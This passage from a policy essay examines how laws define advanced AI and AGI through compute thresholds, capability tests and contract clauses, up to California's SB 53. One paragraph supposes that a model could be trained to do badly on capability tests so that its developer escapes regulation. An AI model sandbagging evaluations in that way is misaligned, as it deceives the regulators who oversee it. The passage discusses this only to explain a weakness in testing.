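A new model design or training method can get more ability out of each operation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs* gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth of the tokens. No compute threshold adjusts for this, so a more efficient method produces a lower compute count.

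Heim and Koessler regard such gains as ordinary progress, since a developer cannot decide to have a better algorithm. The Hyperdimensional newsletter article *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that thresholds give developers one more reason to look for efficient methods. Developers already save millions of dollars by finding them, so the legal incentive probably matters most to a firm just above a threshold. Such a firm may not even need a better method. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, cutting training compute by 10% raises loss by only about 0.5%. A firm that expects to cross a threshold by a few per cent can therefore stay below it with almost no drop in performance, while a firm far above it would have to give up much more.

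Developers can remove duplicates and poor text from training data so that a model learns as much from fewer tokens. Halving the tokens halves the compute counted, even though the model is no weaker. In the EU, data quality is one of the criteria for designating a model that falls below the threshold, but it does not change the compute count.

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger "parent" model, and the EU's count leaves out the compute that trained the parent. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from one above its threshold, while California's law of the same year did not address distillation. New York's approach narrows the gap, but officials would have to establish which model was the parent. That could be difficult if a firm had quietly trained its model on answers from a competitor's public chatbot.

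**Reinforcement learning after pretraining.** *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model then attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Developers also repeat later training often, so recounting compute each time would be a burden.

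That advice suits recent models poorly, because every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. Suppose a firm spends 7×10^24 FLOP on pretraining and the same again on reinforcement learning. The total of 1.4×10^25 is over the EU's threshold, because the AI Act's preamble counts all activities meant to improve a model before release. Heim and Koessler's method would put the model below the threshold. California's 2025 law also expressly includes reinforcement learning, whereas President Biden's order referred to the computing power used in training without listing the stages.

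Running a trained model is called *inference*. A model can use more compute at this stage by working through a problem at length, or by producing many answers and selecting the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability needing 10^26 training FLOP with a single quick answer might need only 10^24 with repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a capable system could fall below every general threshold for advanced models. Ansari finds that none of the EU's threshold, the revoked American order and the British code of practice addresses inference.

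Hooker cites the same research as Heim and Koessler. It estimates that fine-tuning, tools, longer reasoning and other methods used after the main training run can improve a model by the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. Hooker concludes that training compute misses too much. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. They expected such methods to improve most models but not to let small models skip whole generations. The result for o3-mini counts against that expectation, at least for reasoning tasks.

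### How far a fixed line drifts

Better algorithms change what a threshold means even if nobody tries to avoid it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it has fallen to:

original compute × (1/2)^(t/h)

President Biden's order of October 2023 set the American threshold at 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8 months, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 would take about 4.4×10^24 FLOP by October 2026, after four and a half halvings. If the compute halves every 16 months, it would take about 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

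The 8-month rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 results from language models released between 2012 and 2023. The older 16-month rate comes from image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated how much less compute a developer needed to match a well-known image classifier from 2012.

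Newer estimates do not settle the matter. The *Rosetta Stone* paper used three families of Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves ability, then attributed the remaining progress to algorithms. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Two of the families imply a fall of four or five times a year, and the third implies twenty, a result its authors could not explain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates into a halving time of about nine months. The estimate most relevant to his question measures the compute needed to run models rather than to train them, so the pooled rate is only a rough guide for training thresholds.

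| Estimate | Rate | Compute in October 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2020 | Halves every 16 months | 2.1×10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Halves every 8 months (range 5 to 14) | 4.4×10^24 (6.8×10^23 to 1.7×10^25) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Falls 6 times a year (range 1 to 50) | 4.6×10^23 (8×10^20 to 10^26) |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Halves about every 9 months | 6.3×10^24 |

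The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study. This range is close to the interval in the 2024 row of the table, so it is probably not a separate measurement.

A smooth rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which most language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between parameters and training data. The gains were also much larger for big models than for small ones. A regulator who lowered a threshold by a fixed percentage each year could be too strict for several years and then suddenly too lenient.

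Case D, the best general model of its day, used 8×10^25 FLOP, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If its developer trained it in October 2026, reaching the same ability with the methods of October 2023 would have taken about 3.8×10^26 FLOP at the slower rate of improvement, or 1.8×10^27 at the faster one. On either assumption, the model falls below the threshold even though it is more capable than one that would have triggered the American order when it was signed.

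The threshold should fall if the law is meant to cover a fixed level of ability, but rise if it is meant to cover the most advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. A threshold that started at 10^26 and kept pace with that growth would reach 1.25×10^28 after three years, nearly 3,000 times the 4.4×10^24 needed to hold ability constant at the 8-month rate.

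Heim and Koessler see the EU's definition, which refers to "the most advanced" models, as a reason to move its threshold with the frontier. For a law concerned with fixed abilities, they treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast officials might need to lower the threshold. Officials could lower it more slowly because society may learn to defend itself against an ability that was alarming when new, and because a lower threshold would also cover universities and start-ups.

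### More models above the line each year

A threshold that stays put also catches more models as developers spend more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, tried to forecast how many. Their method has four steps:

1. They project the total compute available for AI, which grows about 4.1 times a year in their central case.
2. They assign 40% of it to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
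3. They assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divide the total among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90%.

They ran this simulation 1,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the middle forecast and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results. The first two rows are running totals, and the last counts only new models.

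| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Released that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The research group Epoch AI counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two above 10^26. Both counts are compatible with the forecast for the end of that year, but they came too early to test it. Kumar and Manning's method also gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, when Epoch AI had found 24. This was an easier test, because Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model from actual data. Their check against 2020 to 2023 is weaker still, because they had used those years to build the method.

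The totals differ from the number of models that the EU regulates, because some models are never offered in Europe and others are too narrow to be general-purpose. Epoch AI's data set also leaves out models that do not meet its criteria for notability, which could make the forecast too low. But even 103 models, the bottom of the range for 2028, would be a heavy load for an AI Office that began enforcement with an evaluation unit of 36 people.

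Kumar and Manning suggest instead setting the threshold relative to the largest training run. A regulator could set it at a tenth of the largest model's compute and recalculate it every three months. They forecast that the number of new models above this threshold would stay at about 15 a year. Developers would know the threshold for three months at a time, but training runs can take longer than that. The regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest model used, which its developer may keep secret. Models would fall below the threshold as the largest training runs grew, even if they were still dangerous.

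Hooker proposes a different moving threshold, which would select the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures of risk. She compares it with the EU's poverty line, which moves with median income. Her index could catch an efficient small model that a compute threshold would miss. But a developer could not know its model's percentile until other developers had reported, so it could not apply the test before training, as it can with a compute threshold. The proposal would therefore be better suited to selecting models for government testing than to imposing a duty that carries a fine.

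### California adds a test of cost

In late August 2024, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which tried to keep small developers out of the bill's scope by adding a training cost to the compute threshold. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model also became responsible for the result if it used at least 3×10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

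Developers of covered models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor each year, and be able to shut the models down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

The cost test would have raised the effective threshold automatically. At Heim and Koessler's price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a developer could buy about 1.4×10^26 before reaching $100 million. They cite an estimate that compute per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years, so after one doubling the same budget would buy 2.9×10^26. The bill adjusted the $100 million only for inflation, so small firms would have stayed exempt as chips improved, but they could also have built increasingly capable models outside the law. From 2027 a state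 agency could have reset the compute figures, but not the dollar amounts.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, he argued that smaller, specialised models could be at least as dangerous as large ones, and that the focus on size risked "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, the question the EU's high-risk categories address.

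Newsom was right that the bill would have missed dangerous small models. It would have covered none of the four invented cases, not even Case D. But that gap is a reason to add a test for small models, and the veto also left large models without any new duties. A year later he signed a different law with the same 10^26 threshold.

Adding a lower compute threshold for specialised models would not be simple. Hooker notes that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, was trained with about six times the compute set by the Biden order's biological threshold, without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Heim and Koessler are themselves unsure that compute thresholds make sense in biology, where data quality may matter more and many more developers can afford to train a model that is large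 for the field. The two sides therefore disagree less about Case C, the protein-design model, than about chat models.

### Can anyone check the numbers?

Heim and Koessler say that outsiders can verify compute, but this is more a possibility than an existing practice. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' figures, and that none has set up an independent technical check. He reviewed 20 ways hardware could help monitor or enforce AI rules.

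Some checks are available now. Cloud companies record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in one set of tests. Those tests did not include customers trying to hide their training, and a developer could split its work among several cloud companies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model. This would not have helped much when a developer owned its data centres, since it would have been assessing itself.

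A more direct check would be a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counted its operations. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Regulators who want to verify compute before about 2032 will therefore depend mostly on billing records, inspections and whistleblowers. Even with accurate meters, regulators could not determine from the counts alone which operations counted towards which model.

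Rules for inference are at an earlier stage. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists 20 possible measures, including identity checks on customers, proof of which model a company is really running, and monitoring of a model's written reasoning. For 15 of them, he finds that at least one major provider already uses the necessary technology commercially. This shows that the technology exists, but is little evidence that it would withstand an adversary. He judges none of the measures adequate against a capable state that runs its own models, and someone who can retrain a model can remove the controls built into it. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the measures and gave five of them the same rating.

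An inference rule would also be harder to use as a definition. A developer knows its training budget in advance, but not how long its customers will let the model work on each problem. The same model might be harmless at a cent per question and dangerous at a thousand dollars. Regulators could limit the compute spent on a single task, but a customer could divide the task into many small requests. To detect this, a provider would have to link and examine customers' requests, which would intrude on privacy much more than metering a training run. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, there may be no provider to measure the compute.

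## 2023 to 2026: attempts to make AGI measurable

Regulators count training compute because they cannot easily measure what a model can do. Other definitions are based on ability, and the most ambitious of these concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, to describe systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised a simpler definition of AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

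The best-known wording comes from the charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who tried to apply this to a real system would soon have to answer four questions:

- Which humans? A system might translate better than the average professional but worse than the best.
- Which work? "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages. The total also changes, because work loses much of its market value once software can do it for almost nothing.
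- At what cost? A system that does better accounts than an accountant, at ten times the price, outperforms humans but would replace few of them.
- Do physical tasks count? Much paid work involves lifting, driving, cooking or nursing, so a system without a body might never reach "most".

Karnofsky's 2016 condition about jobs and wages had already addressed some of this by specifying a year, a share of the work and a price. A mission statement doesn't need such detail, because nobody loses money or breaks the law if two readers interpret it differently.

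### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI, including the one in OpenAI's charter, in the Google DeepMind paper *Position*, better known as *Levels of AGI*. They inferred that OpenAI did not mean to require robots, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. They liked the charter's focus on results, but objected that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also objected that a system produces economic value only when people use it, and a company might keep an AGI switched off for legal or safety reasons.

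"Levels of AGI" treats AGI as a series of levels, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. The levels combine *performance*, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, with *generality*, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard. The paper's examples date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
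| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | The game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaGo | None yet |
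| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A system's performance on each task is compared with that of adults who already have the skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at one task does not raise it. In 2023 the leading chatbots already wrote short essays at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them as Emerging AGI because they were weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right.

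The grid specifies which humans a system is compared with, the first question raised by the charter. Morris and colleagues match Legg's version of AGI to the Competent level, where the comparison is with the median skilled adult, and OpenAI's to the Exceptional level, where it is with the top 1%. Two people using these different versions could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

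The grid does not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass. Suppose examiners choose 100 tasks and a model reaches the median skilled adult on 85. The model is a Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80 tasks and only an Emerging one if it is 90. Morris and colleagues declined to set a pass mark, though they expected it to be very high. They also left open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They wanted examiners to keep adding tasks, which would make it harder for developers to prepare for the test but would also move the legal threshold.

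In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality as well as performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that they objected to DeepMind's sorting of every system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. For example, a coding agent that also writes reports and books travel is neither clearly narrow nor clearly general. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, finds that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition or compare AI with people robustly. Establishing the 90th percentile requires testing a decent sample of skilled adults on every task, which is slow and expensive.

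### Ten domains and a percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplied the list of tasks that the DeepMind paper lacked. It defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It bases the tasks on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and counts a system that scores 100% as AGI.

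| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
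| Long-term memory storage | Give the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Mark every "x" in a passage | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

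GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a profile "jagged". They warn that developers can hide a weakness in one area with a strength in another, for example by pasting everything a user has ever said into the model's working memory. They argue that this takes a lot of computing and eventually fails on tasks that take days or weeks. Customers might still reasonably accept a workaround if it does what they need.

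Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is a choice. If they had left out memory storage, GPT-5 would have scored 57 out of 90, or 63%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the averaging because a strong domain can make up for a missing one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores together and takes the tenth root, would have given GPT-5 zero. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the point, noting that a system could score 90% with a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

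The comparison with a "well-educated adult" is also stricter than it sounds, because a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which a university degree does not guarantee. Many graduates would presumably lose points for calculus or musical judgement, so a system could fall short of AGI while outperforming most of its users. The examples are in English and are not culturally neutral, and the test leaves out physical skills.

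*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly for its long record of test construction and its precise comparison group. It adds that the theory's independent origin does not guarantee that later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify a pass are independent, so whoever makes those decisions should disclose them.

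Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the test gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model. The 57% is for GPT-5, released in August 2025, so it is a poor guide to the models on sale in December 2026. Even a newer model's score would not reflect improvement in areas such as mathematics, where GPT-5 already had all ten points.

### The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

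For almost seven years, a large amount of money depended on the meaning of AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

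The charter's wording was too loose for this, so the two companies reportedly added a financial test in 2023, which the news site The Information revealed in December 2024. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which summarises the report, the systems had to both outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and generate maximum returns of about $100 billion for early investors.

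The profit test is a poor measure of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. A brilliant system might earn nothing if its owner gave it away or used it only for research. The test makes more sense as a contract term, because it protected the investors' return. While OpenAI's systems plainly could not earn $100 billion, neither company needed to argue about what intelligence is. But the documents that Willison quotes refer to the "ability" to generate the profits, so if OpenAI had claimed that a new model would earn that much over the next decade, the companies would have been arguing over a sales forecast.

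In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). They also reduced the consequences of a declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

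One of the new terms used a compute threshold. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI by itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute limits. OpenAI said only that these limits were much larger than the systems used to train leading models at the time. Even with legal expertise and direct access to the models, the two companies, like regulators, used compute when they needed a test they could apply in advance.

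In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they removed most of the remaining consequences. Under the amended agreement, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads these words as the end of the AGI clause, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. OpenAI said the changes would bring greater predictability. It had also just published new company principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), focus less on a future AGI and more on present problems.

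The parties first tied the clause to a phrase, then to a sum of money, then to an expert panel's decision, and finally to fixed dates. On Kaplow's account of costs, a vague standard should suit a clause that the parties expect to apply only once, and an expert panel is a sensible way to apply it. They still gave up that approach, probably because neither could plan its business around a decision that might come next year or never. A legislature would find it harder to switch to dates, which can fairly end a licence but can't be used to identify dangerous models.

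### AGI and superintelligence in legal texts

Legislators have used similar wording where less depended on it. On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604*, a U.S. Senate bill that would order the Secretary of Defense to set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill concerned systems "potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as opposed to narrow AI for specific tasks. The committee's senior officials would study how AI might develop towards AGI, how far rivals had progressed, and how the armed forces should use AGI or defend against it.

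The annual defence act of December 2025 required a version of the committee, but without AGI in its name. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The act required the Secretary to set it up by 1 April 2026, and the committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's subject as the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

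The loose definition does little harm in this law because the duties fall on the Pentagon. Officials who cannot agree whether a model is close to AGI can describe the disagreement in their report. No company risks a fine for misreading the definition, so fair notice is not a problem.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of "advanced" AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Developers that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Under the bill, a system is advanced if its training took more than 10^26 operations.

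The bill also defines artificial superintelligence by ability. Such a system could work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, would match or exceed human performance across most domains, and might be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. This definition sets out what the government should test for, but not which developers must submit to testing. Heim and Koessler recommend the same division, using compute to select models and tests to judge them.

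The terms are not used consistently. "Superintelligence" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires roughly the same level of intelligence as "artificial general intelligence" in Rounds's bill, plus autonomy and self-modification. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence Study* (2026), a background paper for state legislators, sets a higher bar than either bill, defining AGI as a model that can perform *any* intellectual task a human can. A single failure would disqualify a system under "any", whereas under "most" it could fail at nearly half of all tasks and still qualify. A court that had to interpret an undefined reference to AGI could find support for either reading.

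### A treaty that falls back on compute

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that campaigns against building superintelligence, uses an even higher threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". They think building it with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction, and they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt until developers can build it safely.

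Nobody could enforce a ban worded in those terms before the banned thing existed, which is the objection Hernandez raised against definitions by outcome. The draft therefore regulates the inputs:

- Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP is forbidden.
- Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone who gathers computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

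These limits are very low. Meta's Llama 3 70B, trained with 6.3×10^24 FLOP, was already over the upper one in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose them because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they consider setting a threshold too high far worse than setting it too low. Whether readers find this convincing depends on how likely they think extinction is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance would justify the halt, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million would see the limits as a ban on thousands of useful and harmless models.

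Better algorithms would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable each year, so the draft also restricts research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence". The compute limits settle most cases about training runs but not about research, where the draft returns to a vague standard. A method for training chatbots more efficiently saves electricity and also brings superintelligence closer, and an official would have to decide which effect counts.

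### AGI as a trigger for legal duties

If a legislature went further and imposed safety duties on any company whose model was an AGI, the uneven abilities of real systems would immediately cause problems. Under a law with a threshold of 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' score, a developer could stay exempt by leaving out a single domain. A model that could not process sound would score at most 90%, however well it reasoned, planned or wrote software, and the developer could sell a separate program for speech. The legislature would have to specify whether the test applied to the model or the whole system, and whether two products that customers always use together count as one.

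A threshold of 60% or 80% would make this harder, but the result would depend more on the graders' judgement. If two graders differed by half a point in each domain, always in the same direction, their totals would be five points apart. GPT-5 could then have passed or failed a 60% test depending on who marked it.

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on questions very similar to those in the test, and some do, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise examiners to rephrase questions or write new ones. If a high score triggered legal duties, a company that wanted to avoid regulation would prefer a low one, and could train its model to do badly or give examiners a version without its best tools. Rephrasing the questions does not help against a model trained to fail. Examiners would need access to the company's internal versions and records, and the law would need to penalize concealing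 ability.

Experts disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could handle many subjects and kinds of task. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in a 2024 interview that people would not agree on the month or even the year of AGI's arrival. In 2026 the research firm Forrester announced that a model called Astra met the definition of AGI that the firm had published 13 months earlier. Its article, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, placed the model at the lowest of four stages of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has also suggested that some commercial models may have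 reached a kind of AGI. It warns that AI companies' definitions tend to reflect the strengths of their own products.

Forrester at least kept to a definition it had written down in advance. If a statute did not define AGI, a prosecutor could quote Forrester or Amodei, and the defence could quote Hendrycks and colleagues' 57%. The North Dakota paper notes that disagreement over whether AGI exists has already come up in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit between two of OpenAI's founders.

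The most serious weakness would remain even if everyone agreed on the test, because a system can be dangerous long before it is general. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pandemic virus and one that can attack power grids and banks. Their ten domains cover what an educated adult can do, and most educated adults can do neither of these things. Safety duties that began only at AGI could therefore come too late for both threats. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system gains its skills matters, because strong chemical engineering skills without strong ethical reasoning may be dangerous.

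### The reply from ordinary law

A supporter of AGI as a legal category could reply to these criticisms that lawyers work with vaguer terms every day. "Reasonable care" has no list of tasks, no weights and no pass mark, yet courts use it to decide who pays for accidents. The EU already imposes duties on providers of models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, though it has not published a specific level. Ten domains with sample questions look precise by comparison. Hendrycks and colleagues expect graders to disagree sometimes, but anyone can examine a grader's reasons and decide whether they are sound, much as judges do with expert witnesses.

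A scored test would make "AGI" less vague as a legal term, because a statute could name the test, the examiners and the pass mark. Developers would then have much better notice of what the law covers than the term alone gives them. This partly answers Schuett, who doubted in 2019 that any definition of AGI could be precise enough for law.

The reply is less convincing on timing. A driver can apply "reasonable care" when it matters, by slowing down on seeing fog, but a developer learns its model's score only after training, as with any capability test. A forecast from smaller models could help, but it would be an estimate of a score that is itself partly a matter of judgement. The reply also leaves open whether general ability is the right thing to measure. General ability may well be relevant to a law against job losses or loss of human control, but a virology test would be more useful for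 a law against biological weapons.

### The four cases

The ability tests and the two compute-based proposals sort the invented cases quite differently.

| Case | Levels of AGI | Ten-domain score | Hawley–Blumenthal threshold | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: small model that ranks job applicants | Narrow | Close to zero | Below | Unrestricted |
| B: small firm's chat model, 4×10^25 FLOP | General, probably at least Emerging | Needs testing | Below | Forbidden |
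| C: protein-design model, 10^24 FLOP | Narrow, possibly Superhuman | Close to zero | Below | Exactly at the upper limit |
| D: best general model of its day, 8×10^25 FLOP | General, at the highest level yet reached | Needs testing | Below | Forbidden |

Case C fits the definitions of AGI least well. It might surpass every scientist at designing proteins, as AlphaFold does at predicting their structures, and still score almost nothing because it cannot read a story or remember a name. The DeepMind grid at least has a category for superhuman narrow systems, but a law that applied only to the "general" column would not cover Case C.

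Case D may or may not be an AGI, depending on when its developer built it. GPT-4 was among the best general models of 2023 and scored 27%. The developer of a model released in December 2026 would have to commission the tests and then argue over the scores. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover the model, because its training took less than 10^26 operations. The treaty would forbid both B and D without any test of what they can do.

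## 2025 and 2026: laws that combine several tests

By 2025, every test for advanced AI had known weaknesses, and legislators began to combine tests, starting in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern the most capable models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that thresholds are imperfect but necessary. It advised lawmakers to plan for changes to both what a threshold measures and its numerical value. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

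### The tests in SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) builds up its scope from three definitions:

- A *foundation model* is one that a developer trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.
- A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.
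- A *large frontier developer* is a developer of a frontier model that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The generality test excludes Case C, the protein-design model, however much compute its developer uses. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the compute threshold, so some duties can begin before the model exists. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a rich company cannot avoid the strictest duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary.

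According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed earlier drafts of the bill by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and by removing foundation models below the compute threshold.

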